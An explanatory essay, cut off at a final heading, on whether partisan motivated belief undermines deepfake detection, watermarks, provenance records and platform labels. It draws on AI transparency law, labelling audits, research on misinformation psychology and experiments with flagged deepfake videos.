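# Does motivated belief make detecting synthetic media largely irrelevant?

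## How are detection and provenance supposed to reduce harm, and what would make them irrelevant?

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media showing a person saying or doing something they did not. As realistic fakes became cheap to make, lawmakers, social media platforms and AI companies turned to measures that reveal which items are synthetic: software that detects fakes, hidden marks in the output of AI tools, records of where a file came from, and on-screen labels. These measures mostly rest on the assumption that someone who learns a clip is fake will believe it less and act accordingly. Critics doubt this because they think people believe and share what suits their own side. On that view, correctly identifying a clip as fake changes few minds, and better detectors would change few more.

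### Detectors, watermarks, records and labels

Detection means judging from a file itself, by software or by eye, whether AI made or altered it. Developers train the software on real and generated examples until it recognizes the statistical traces that generators leave. Those traces differ between generators, and the compression and resizing that platforms apply to uploads can make a detector less reliable. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) treats both as continuing problems. It also cites a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues in which unaided people did not do significantly better than chance, although some kinds of training and assistance helped.

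A watermark is a signal that an AI tool adds to an image, sound or video while generating it, too faint for people to notice but readable by matching software. Google's SynthID works this way. Because the signal is part of the content, it can survive copying that removes the file's metadata, though deliberate manipulation can damage it. A watermark identifies only the output of tools that apply one, so a forger can avoid it by using a tool that does not.

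Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was edited. The main industry standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, AI tool or editing program writes statements into the file (this model generated the image, that program cropped it) and signs them cryptographically, so changing them later invalidates the signature. A valid signature doesn't establish that what the picture seems to show is true. A signed photograph with a false caption can mislead as much as an unsigned one, and a screenshot doesn't carry over the record. When the record survives, it can also help show that genuine footage is authentic. This matters because people can benefit from dismissing authentic evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

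Labels are the part that audiences see. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how someone made the content, while a harm label warns that content is false or could mislead, however it was made. A real video passed off as footage of a different war needs a harm label even though AI didn't make it, and an honest AI illustration needs only a process label. Platforms add process labels automatically when they find a watermark, a Content Credential or the mark of their own AI tools, and they also rely on creators to disclose how they made the content.

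### What the law requires

The European Union's main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, whose text as it has stood since July 2026 is on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. Providers, the companies that develop generative AI systems, must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. Deployers, who use such systems professionally, must disclose a deepfake to viewers no later than their first exposure to it. The Act's definition of "deep fake" is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes realistic fabrications of objects, places and events as well as people. The disclosure for evidently artistic or satirical works may be discreet enough not to spoil them.

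According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be able to perceive a deployer's disclosure without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The Act does not cover private persons, according to the same page, so someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons and posts it on social media has no duty to label it. This leaves a considerable gap for political fakes, because ordinary users could make and spread many of them.

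These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output, a deadline that has now passed. The Omnibus left the duties in Article 50 unchanged and amended only the paragraph on codes of practice (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A voluntary code now sets out how companies can comply, and by 18 November it had 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (European Commission, 2026).

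A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to elections. It lists prominent markings on realistic fabricated content as one measure they could take. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a clear expectation, reinforced by official guidance, but not a direct obligation.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio. Its first duties began on 2 August 2026 and applied only to systems with more than one million monthly users. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) summarised them at the time as a hidden disclosure in the output, the option of a visible one, and a free public detection tool. On 30 September, SB 1000 removed the user threshold with immediate effect and rewrote the detection and provenance duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps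 AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A 2025 amendment, AB 853, had already extended the Act to large online platforms, requiring them from 1 January 2027 to detect provenance data in the content they carry and show users whether AI generated or altered it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*.

### How often a label appears

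In an early systematic check of platform labelling in autumn 2025, the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

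Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded 17 files from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and waited 24 hours. Not every platform accepted every file, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%). Instagram did best, labelling 14 of 17, which was much better than in March. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the two tests used different mixtures of tools, and 17 files from one account is a small sample. The misses are hard to excuse on technical grounds, because 15 of the 17 files carried signals that freely available tools could read. The platforms also stripped most of those signals from the files they served to users, leaving only the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read.

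Media from a co-operative researcher who leaves every signal intact are easier to label than ordinary public posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 recent public posts from the four platforms, using risk-related search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump" and a few terms about AI itself, and annotated 500 by hand. Of the 400 found with the risk-related terms, 43 were deepfakes in the broad legal sense, and the platforms had labelled 14 of these (33%). The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is small and came from a keyword search, so it does not give a rate for any platform as a whole. The coders counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication, so they may have missed the best fakes.

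Even when a post has an AI label, viewers can easily miss it. Only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

### The chain from signal to behaviour

For a label to reduce harm through its audience, several things must happen in order. A signal must exist and reach viewers in a form they notice. They must accept that it is correct, discount what the clip seemed to show, and then act differently, for example by not sharing the clip or not letting it influence their vote.

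The links multiply, so moderate losses at each add up to a large one. Take an invented case. A label reaches 50% of a clip's viewers, 80% of those viewers credit it, and among those who credit it the label removes 60% of the clip's influence. The share of influence averted is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24,

or 24%. None of these is a measured value. With perfect coverage the figure would rise to 48%, still less than half. With coverage of 33%, the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in risky contexts, it would fall to about 16%. (Even this borrows loosely, since a share of posts is not a share of viewers: one unlabelled clip with eight million views outweighs a great many labelled ones that nobody watched.)

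The multiplication also assumes that viewers who believe the label are as susceptible to the clip as those who do not. Suppose instead that the 20% who reject the label account for half of the clip's influence, because the clip was made to please them. The label then acts on only half of the influence among the viewers it reaches, and the share averted drops to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15%. A survey finding that four in five people trust AI labels would not reveal this drop.

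Better technology and stricter law mainly raise the first number, the share of viewers whom a correct label reaches. They may also raise the second a little, if viewers come to regard labels as accurate. The argument that detection and provenance are irrelevant concerns the later links, which engineers can do much less to influence.

### Three objections that people run together

One of LeeYouk's interviewees described how difficult it was to correct a parent who had shared fabricated footage. The story is consistent with at least three different failures, so it does not establish that the parent believed the footage because they wanted to.

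The parent may have rejected the correction because it was unwelcome. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the most accurate one. A viewer who enjoys a video that embarrasses the other party decides that the detector made a mistake or that the platform is biased. The chain fails at the step where the viewer has to believe the label. This failure should be selective, since the same viewer might gladly accept the same label on a clip that embarrasses their own party.

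Or the parent may have accepted that the footage was fake and gone on thinking of the events or people in it much as before. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information still affects people's judgements after they learn that it is false. Here the viewer sees the label and believes it, but the label removes too little of the clip's influence. This requires no partisan motive and could happen just as easily with a fake about a stranger.

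Alternatively, the parent may not have cared much whether the footage was real, and shared it to amuse friends or to show which side they were on. When people share a clip for partisan reasons, their beliefs may be accurate, and the failure is at the last link, between what they think and what they do. A label can still help if it stays with the clip when it reaches people who do care, which is one reason it matters that platforms strip provenance signals from files.

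Only the first of these is motivated belief in the strict sense. They also call for different remedies. A verdict from a more trustworthy source might help a viewer who distrusts the detector, but not one who already agrees that the clip is fake.

### Discernment and the acceptance threshold

Discernment is the ability to tell true items from false ones. The acceptance threshold is how convincing an item must seem before a person calls it true. In experiments on these questions, a change in one is easily mistaken for a change in the other.

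Suppose someone looks at ten true and ten false news items and accepts eight of the true ones and three of the false. A simple measure of discernment is the gap between the two rates, here 50 percentage points. After a warning about deepfakes, the same person accepts six of the true items and one of the false. The gap is still 50 points, so they have become more skeptical but no better at telling true from false. An experiment that tested only false items would make the warning look successful, because it would miss the two true items the person no longer believes.

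Partisan bias means accepting claims that favour one's own side more readily than claims that don't, whether true or false. A biased person can still tell true from false fairly well. For example, someone might accept nine of ten true items and four of ten false ones when the items flatter their party, but six of ten true items and one of ten false ones when they do not. The gap between true and false items is 50 percentage points in both cases, even though this person applies a much lower threshold to items that flatter their party. So evidence of partisan bias does not by itself show that people cannot tell true from false, or that they would ignore a reliable signal if they had one.

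### A strong thesis and a weak one

The claim that motivated belief makes detection irrelevant has a strong and a weak version. The strong thesis is that telling audiences what is fake changes almost nothing. In the invented case, this would mean that labels avert something like 2% of the clip's influence instead of 24%. With labels reaching half the viewers, that would happen if only about 7% of those viewers believed the label, or if 80% believed it but it removed only 5% of the clip's influence on them. The weak thesis is that detection changes less than its advocates assume, because audience bias and lingering influence reduce the gains.

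In *Misinformation Reloaded?*, a 2023 article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, in part because demand, more than supply, limits how much false content people consume. That is close to a premise of the strong thesis. But they were responding to alarm about AI, not assessing the value of labels, and their argument about demand is compatible with labels helping people who come across a fake without having looked for it.

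Experiments on labels count against the strong thesis. According to LeeYouk, Wittenberg and colleagues found that process labels and harm labels both reduced belief in misleading posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images.

The weak thesis has more support. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) state their finding in the title of their paper, *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that participants became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI-generated ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues want more and better labelling, but they write that it is not a complete answer.

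Some advocates of provenance would blame the platforms rather than viewers. Brendan Quinn, who heads the International Press Telecommunications Council, an industry standards body, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA at once and lack only the will. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's Act, took the audit as proof that voluntary commitments by the companies "cannot be taken seriously". If labels have had disappointing results so far more because they are missing than because viewers are stubborn, the new legal duties should improve those results. Coverage figures cannot settle whether that is the case, which depends on how people respond to the correct labels they do see, above all the people most inclined to believe the clip.

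Both theses are about persuasion. A platform can remove a clip, or a bank can refuse a cloned voice, without convincing an audience of anything, so detection could matter in those cases even if the strong thesis were true of every viewer.

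## Do people believe false claims because they want to?

Most psychologists accept that Democrats and Republicans often judge the same claim differently, but they disagree about why. The strong thesis requires that people believe what they want to be true and resist evidence against it. If people instead believe false claims because they aren't paying attention, or because they have learned different things, a reliable notice that a clip is fake gives them information they lacked.

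### Rival explanations of the partisan gap

In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016), the Yale law professor Dan Kahan describes motivated reasoning as unconscious and says that in politics its goal is to protect one's place in a group. That group need not be a party. Kahan writes on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that few ordinary people define themselves by ideology. They care about the people they share ties with, and political outlook is a convenient proxy for those ties. Someone who correctly says at a family dinner that a video humiliating the other side's candidate is fake may lose standing with relatives.

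The psychologists Jay Van Bavel and Andrea Pereira proposed a related model in 2018, in which people need to see their own party in a good light compared with the other one. Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023) tested it against two similar explanations, in which people don't care how their party looks but prefer either news that supports their values or news that fits stereotypes they already hold. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Identity concerns drive belief*.

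People with a motive to reject evidence may still be swayed by it. In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed people research that linked heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more harshly than other participants did, which looks like motivated reasoning. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?* that these women also moved a long way towards the research's conclusion when they estimated their own risk. A viewer who objects to a label marking a clip as synthetic might likewise believe the clip less.

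Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had earlier proposed the best-known alternative in *Lazy, not biased* (2019), arguing that people fall for false headlines mostly because they do not stop to think. Their evidence came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. People who scored well were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines favored their own side.

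If people reason to defend their group, as Kahan's theory holds, the best reasoners should defend it best, and the partisan gap should be widest among them. Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023), in *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, reviewed 87 articles on the psychology of fake news and thought it too early to dismiss motivated reasoning. They concluded that analytical thinking protects people only when they direct it at whether the claim is true.

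People may also believe false claims without being lazy or wanting them to be true. Partisans follow different news, so they bring different knowledge to a new claim and accept it if it fits what they know. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association attributes partisan bias to both selective news exposure and motivated thinking.

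### Why the gap alone cannot decide

Suppose two people watch a clip that seems to show a governor taking a bribe. Both think such a clip is four times as likely to surface if he takes bribes as if he does not. Before watching, one of them put the chance that he was corrupt at 50%, and the other put it at 10%. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

1:1 × 4 = 4:1, or 80%

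1:9 × 4 = 4:9, or about 31%.

One viewer now calls the accusation true and the other calls it false, though they gave the clip the same weight. If they got their starting beliefs from news outlets that lean towards different parties, a researcher would record a partisan gap, even though neither viewer based their belief on what they wanted to be true.

The same thing happens with trust in sources. Suppose an unfamiliar outlet, equally likely to be good (right nine times in ten) or worthless (right half the time), reports that the governor took the bribe. A reader who already thought this 80% likely should now put the chance that the outlet is good at 60%, while a reader who thought it 20% likely should put that chance at 34%. It's reasonable to trust a messenger less when the message seems implausible, so even open partisan distrust of a news source does not prove motivated reasoning.

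In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that this problem undermines many of the field's best-known experiments. In what they call an Outcome Switching design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion favours the participant's side. In a Party Cues design, researchers vary whether a friendly or a hostile source endorses the same information. Both designs change how welcome the information is, but they also change other influences on reasoning, including how well the information fits what the participant already believes.

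In 2013 Kahan ran an experiment of the first kind, in which participants judged the validity of the Cognitive Reflection Test. He described the test to them as a measure of open-minded thinking, then told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it and others that climate sceptics do. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid when told that believers scored higher, and those on the right did the opposite. The difference was largest among participants who had scored highest on the test themselves. Kahan's theory predicts this, but it could also arise without any motive. Someone who has mostly met thoughtful believers and careless sceptics has some reason to doubt a test that ranks sceptics higher.

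Partisans may still be biased. Their prior beliefs may come from earlier motivated reasoning, and if so, controlling for those beliefs hides part of the bias researchers are trying to measure.

### How well people judge headlines, and how far bias moves them

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether news headlines were true. It used signal detection theory to separate discernment from the acceptance threshold.

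In this model, every headline gives a reader an impression of truth, strong or weak. The impressions form two bell curves, one for true headlines and one for false. True headlines give stronger impressions on average, but the curves overlap. Discernment is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold is the strength of impression above which the reader answers "true".

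People got about 68% of the headlines right, with nearly equal accuracy on true and false ones. Their discernment was 1.19. Moving two standard deviations along the researchers' scale of congeniality, roughly from a fairly uncongenial headline to a fairly congenial one, shifted the threshold by 0.29 on the scale used for discernment (95% credible interval 0.22 to 0.37). The estimated effect on discernment was 0.1, with an interval that included zero. Democrats had better discernment than Republicans in this material, but the researchers found no credible difference in how much congeniality biased each party.

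Partisan bias is real, but it mainly affects the threshold for accepting a claim as true. This partly explains why Kahan's camp and Pennycook and Rand's disagree, since a researcher who looks for bias only in discernment will find little of it.

Sultan and colleagues could not tell why congeniality has this effect. In the six studies that asked about familiarity, people were far more willing to accept headlines they recognised, with a threshold shift of 1.03. People may already have seen the congenial headlines, and the researchers acknowledge that familiarity could explain some or all of the congeniality effect.

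The data have other limits. Participants judged headlines, sometimes with a picture, rather than videos. About half of the items were false, a much higher share than most people meet online. The political comparison excluded independents. And asking people whether a headline is true makes them think about truth, which an entertaining clip in a feed does not do.

### Are careful thinkers more biased?

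Sultan and colleagues found that congeniality had a slightly larger effect on the threshold among people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, with an interaction of 0.16. They advise caution because this interaction is small and larger single studies have failed to find it.

High scorers also had much better discernment, though, and this matters more for what they end up believing. Combining the published estimates gives someone one standard deviation above the average score a congeniality bias of about 0.37 and discernment of about 1.5. For someone one standard deviation below the average, the figures are about 0.21 and 0.9. On these estimates, the high scorer accepts roughly 24% of fairly congenial false headlines, despite being more biased, while the low scorer accepts roughly 40%.

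Other researchers have found no extra bias. In two studies in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection had better discernment, but their scores had no robust link to partisan bias. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand studied how beliefs change. They asked Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true, and after each one showed a signal reading TRUE or FALSE, which participants knew was right two times in three.

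The researchers could use that information to calculate what each person should believe afterwards. Someone who was 80% sure of a statement and then sees FALSE should drop to 67%, because odds of 4:1 become 2:1. Someone who started at 20% should drop to 11%. The two should still disagree, so the researchers compared each person's later belief with that person's own correct figure. People who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to it and showed little sign of favouring their own party more than low scorers did. However, a one-word signal with a known error rate is much simpler than a political argument, which gives people more room to invent excuses.

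### Experiments that hold knowledge equal

To rule out differences in knowledge, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, gave people a new loyalty. Participants took a personality quiz, which Tyler Hubeny called "phony" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*. The researchers then assigned them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

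Across two experiments with 1,411 American adults, people had a lower threshold for judging statements true when they favoured their new team than when they favoured the other. People were assigned to teams at random, so differences in prior knowledge cannot explain the result. This is the best evidence so far that attachment to a group can cause partisan bias in judgements of truth. It is unclear how much of the bias in real politics has this cause. The effect could be larger there because lifelong party loyalty is much stronger than loyalty to Team Spain. But people also know more about their own country's politics than most Americans know about Spanish and Greek Nobel laureates, which could leave less room for wishful guessing.

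In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) kept real parties and real political questions, and removed the problem of differing priors in another way. One question gave the American murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave their median guess, the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A message then told them the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

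Suppose the message is "higher". True News sends it when the answer really is higher, which the participant has just said has a probability of one half. Fake News sends it when the answer is really lower, which also has a probability of one half. So

P("higher" | True News) = P("higher" | Fake News) = 1/2.

The message gives no information about its source. A Bayesian would therefore keep her initial estimate of the source, however unusual her views on crime, because the message compares the murder rate with her own guess. If people trust "higher" more when it suits their party, their prior beliefs about the murder rate can't be the reason.

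Participants in Thaler's study rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that did not. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between, which suggests that people gave welcome news too much credit and unwelcome news too little. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

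The design does depend on people reporting their true medians. Someone who really expects a murder rate of 70 but writes down 60 has good reason to believe "higher". Thaler checked for this and concluded that such misreporting did not drive the results. He also paid participants according to their accuracy, so they had something to lose by cheerleading, which means professing a belief they knew to be false. (*Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* treats cheerleading and sincere motivated belief as separate problems.)

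In Thaler's most troubling result, participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics. They tended to be wrong in the direction that suited them, and Fake News, which always gave them the opposite of the truth, confirmed their mistakes.

The 9-point gap is still modest. In Thaler's model, people treat desire like a piece of evidence and add it to the real evidence. If their assessments centred on 50%, the gap would mean 54.5% for welcome news and 45.5% for unwelcome news, so desire would shift the odds by a factor of about 1.2 in each direction. A test that is right nine times in ten shifts them by a factor of 9. This comparison assumes that desire has no larger effect when the evidence is strong, which Thaler's experiment could not test because he deliberately left people with no evidence to use.

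Little and Nunnari (2025) ran a test with more realistic information in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* They relied on another property of Bayesian reasoning, that the order in which facts arrive should not affect the final belief. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, a party's endorsement should matter more when people see it before the arguments than after them. Participants read about real American ballot proposals, with endorsements and reasons in varying order. Endorsements from their own party moved them a great deal, more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. But the order made no difference to their views, and they were no better at remembering reasons that suited their party.

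The result changed in another experiment, in which Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Assigned supporters said they would vote for the proposal more often than assigned opponents did. The difference was about 7% among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari suspect that motivated reasoning is less common than people think and occurs mainly when someone is trying to win an argument.

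They chose proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the proposals may not have threatened anyone's identity much. A clip of one's own candidate taking a bribe would be a harder test. Still, their results are compatible with Thaler's. Partisans lean towards the answer they like when they have nothing else to go on, but they may still use good information when they get it.

### What better evidence does for a biased judge

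Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how much a biased person gains from better evidence. The person in this example has a discernment of 1.2, about the average that Sultan and colleagues found. Zero is halfway between the two bell curves, so false items centre on −0.6 and true items on +0.6. An unbiased person would set the threshold at zero. This person sets it at −0.15 for congenial items and +0.15 for uncongenial ones, a difference of 0.3, close to the estimate from the pooled data.

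The share of false items the person accepts is the area under the false bell curve that lies above the threshold. For congenial items, the threshold is 0.45 standard deviations above the curve's centre, so the person accepts about 33% of the false ones. For uncongenial items, it is 0.75 standard deviations above the centre, so the person accepts about 23%.

Now suppose better evidence doubles the person's discernment to 2.4 while the bias stays the same. False items centre on −1.2, so the distances grow to 1.05 and 1.35.

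| Share of items accepted as true | Discernment 1.2 | Discernment 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial falsehoods | 33% | 15% |
| Uncongenial falsehoods | 23% | 9% |
| Congenial truths | 77% | 91% |
| Uncongenial truths | 67% | 85% |

The person is as biased as before and still accepts more falsehoods from their own side than from the other side. But they accept fewer than half as many congenial falsehoods as before, and they reject fewer truths that they dislike. The partisan gap on false items shrinks from 10 points to 6 because fewer items are doubtful enough for the threshold to decide the answer. The person would still accept 33% of congenial falsehoods only if their threshold for them fell from −0.15 to −0.75, which is five times the original shift. Evidence that people are biased is therefore not enough to show that detection is useless to them.

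The doubling is invented, and no one has shown that a label has that effect. Sultan and colleagues give a more realistic figure: discernment was 0.44 higher when headlines appeared with the name of their source. In the example, a gain of that size would cut acceptance of congenial falsehoods from 33% to about 25%. The estimate comes from comparing headlines across many studies, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to it.

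The example's most important assumption is that people use the new evidence, and use it equally for both sides. If they instead use it only when it exposes the other side's fakes, discernment rises to 2.4 for uncongenial items and stays at 1.2 for congenial ones. They then accept 9% of uncongenial falsehoods and still accept 33% of congenial ones, so the gap widens from 10 points to 24. Better detection would then help partisans spot their opponents' fakes but not their own side's, which is close to what the strong thesis predicts.

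Some evidence counts against such a complete refusal. The source names helped Republicans more than Democrats, even though Democrats had better discernment to begin with. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments on party cues, the signals that tell voters where their party stands. Giving people information about a policy made them rely less on the cue, while getting them to think harder did not. This suggests that they had lacked information to think about. But partisans may be less willing to accept a notice that a favourite clip is fake, because they would have to admit that someone fooled them, which they don't have to do when they depart from a party cue.

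## Why does a fake still influence people who know it is fake?

For decades before deepfakes existed, psychologists studied the continued influence effect, in which a falsehood keeps influencing people after it has been corrected. They mostly used short written stories whose readers had nothing to gain from believing the false part.

### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment dates from 1988, and the psychologists Johnson and Seifert introduced its best-known version in 1994. Participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire, one of which blames flammable materials stored carelessly in a closet. Some later read that the closet was empty, others get no correction, and a third group reads a version that never mentions the materials. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness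 of a given correction?* reports that people who read the correction usually rely on the flammable materials less than those who don't, but still more than those who never heard of them. The corrected group does so despite remembering the details of the story well.

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, and a correction leaves a gap in it. For example, a reader who learns that flammable materials did not cause a fire no longer has a cause for it. The gap is uncomfortable, so the reader keeps using the complete but false account. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments that support this explanation, in which a replacement cause, such as arson, could eliminate the false account's influence.

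The other main explanation is that the falsehood and its correction are separate memories, so a question about the fire can bring back the falsehood alone. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* summarises a theory that information stays in memory once a person has taken it in, and comes to mind again whether or not it is correct. For synthetic media, the gap explanation suggests that a label should come with an account of what really happened, while the recall explanation suggests that viewers need a reminder of the correction when they form a judgement.

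On average, a falsehood keeps only a small influence after it is corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the remaining influence amounted to a correlation of 0.05. That is about 0.1 standard deviations (SD), where an SD is the usual spread of people's answers and 0.2 counts as small. The result was barely statistically significant. Corrections worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time had passed before the correction.

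### Three experiments with a flagged deepfake

In the warehouse story, the correction comes after the falsehood, but a label can come before a video. A viewer who knows from the start that the video is fake might find it easier to ignore. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using videos they made themselves so no participant could have seen them before.

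Their first experiment had 175 American participants. In a one-minute video, a fictional local official named John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits taking a bribe. The researchers had replaced the actor's face with another man's. Before watching, 75 participants read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". The other 100 read no warning and saw a control version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The researchers labelled the midpoint "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fabricated video.

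The control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group 0.87, a difference of 0.96 SD. The warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office. Of the 75 warned viewers, 52 said they believed the video was a deepfake. These 52 averaged 0.87 too, so the other 23 must have averaged about the same. Twenty-eight of the 52 explained that they thought Carter guilty because of what he said in the video.

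The second experiment, with 275 Americans, included people who saw the deepfake without a warning, which makes it possible to calculate the warning's effect. Some participants instead saw the real footage, in which the original actor speaks the same script. Others got a generic warning that deepfakes exist. The control group averaged −0.29.

| Mean guilt rating | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
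|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43 points. With the specific warning it raised the rating by 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91 points. The share of its influence that the warning removed is

(2.43 − 0.91) / 2.43 = 0.63,

or 63%. Only 34 people were in the warned group, so the estimate is rough. Taking the published test statistic for the 0.91 and treating the 2.43 as exact, the 95% range runs from about 34% to 91%.

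These figures can replace two of the invented ones in the chain from signal to behaviour, where 80% of viewers believed a label and the label removed 60% of the clip's influence on them. In the experiment, 82% of those who got the specific warning believed the video was a deepfake. Among all viewers who got either warning and thought the video was fake, the average guilt rating was 0.43, so about 70% of the influence had gone. The strong thesis would hold only if these figures were far lower.

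The generic warning complicates that reading because it removed 58% of the deepfake's influence, almost as much as the specific warning, without making viewers any more likely to say that the video was fake. Viewers seem to have become more reluctant to convict anyone based on a video. The same caution reduced the real video's influence, by 28% after the generic warning and by 36% when the researchers falsely flagged it as a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings for this reason. They also see the effect of false flagging as an opening for the liar's dividend, since a guilty official could call genuine footage fake and expect some viewers to doubt it.

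The third experiment used an embarrassing act instead of a crime. In a two-minute video, a fictional vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating a burger. The researchers generated the fake version with AI from three minutes of footage of the actor telling another story. Among the 223 British participants, 88% of those who saw the fake without a warning thought the confession was true and gave the video as the reason, compared with 56% of those who were warned. The 30 warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake still averaged 0.67, and the other 20 warned viewers must have averaged about 1.6. This experiment had no control group, so nobody knows what people would have thought of Palmer without hearing her confess.

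When viewers explained why they thought the videos were fake, most pointed to something they had seen, such as a visual defect. Among those who had received the specific warning, only 12 of 28 in the second experiment and 6 of 30 in the third mentioned it. Yet people in the second experiment who saw the deepfake without a warning did not, on average, notice anything wrong with it. The warning probably prompted viewers to look for flaws, and they then relied more on what they saw than on the warning itself. It may therefore lose some of its effect as generators stop leaving visible flaws.

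### Were the viewers making a mistake?

Clark and Lewandowsky concede that their set-up may explain part of the result. Both John Carter and the deepfake of him are fictional. Filmgoers call a character a murderer while knowing the film is fiction, and participants may likewise have treated the video as the experimenters' way of telling the story. Nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested this, but the researchers say they cannot rule it out. Their attention check may also have biased the sample. It asked viewers of the confession where Carter said the money was hidden, so it excluded anyone who read the warning and stopped listening.

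Viewers can also be unsure about a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they sorted the answers, so a viewer who thought the video was only "maybe" a deepfake counted as believing the warning. Such a person has good reason to let the video count a little. Suppose a viewer thinks an official is 10% likely to be corrupt, gives a flagged confession a 20% chance of being genuine, and would put his guilt at 80% if it were. The viewer should then put his guilt at

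0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24,

or 24%, more than double the starting figure. This viewer has made no error and has no wish to think badly of the official.

The warning also gave participants less information than a correction does. In the warehouse story, participants learn that the closet was empty, which contradicts the falsehood. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, participants learned that a video was fabricated, but Carter could still have taken a bribe. Process labels on real platforms have the same limitation.

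### A larger test with a fake witness

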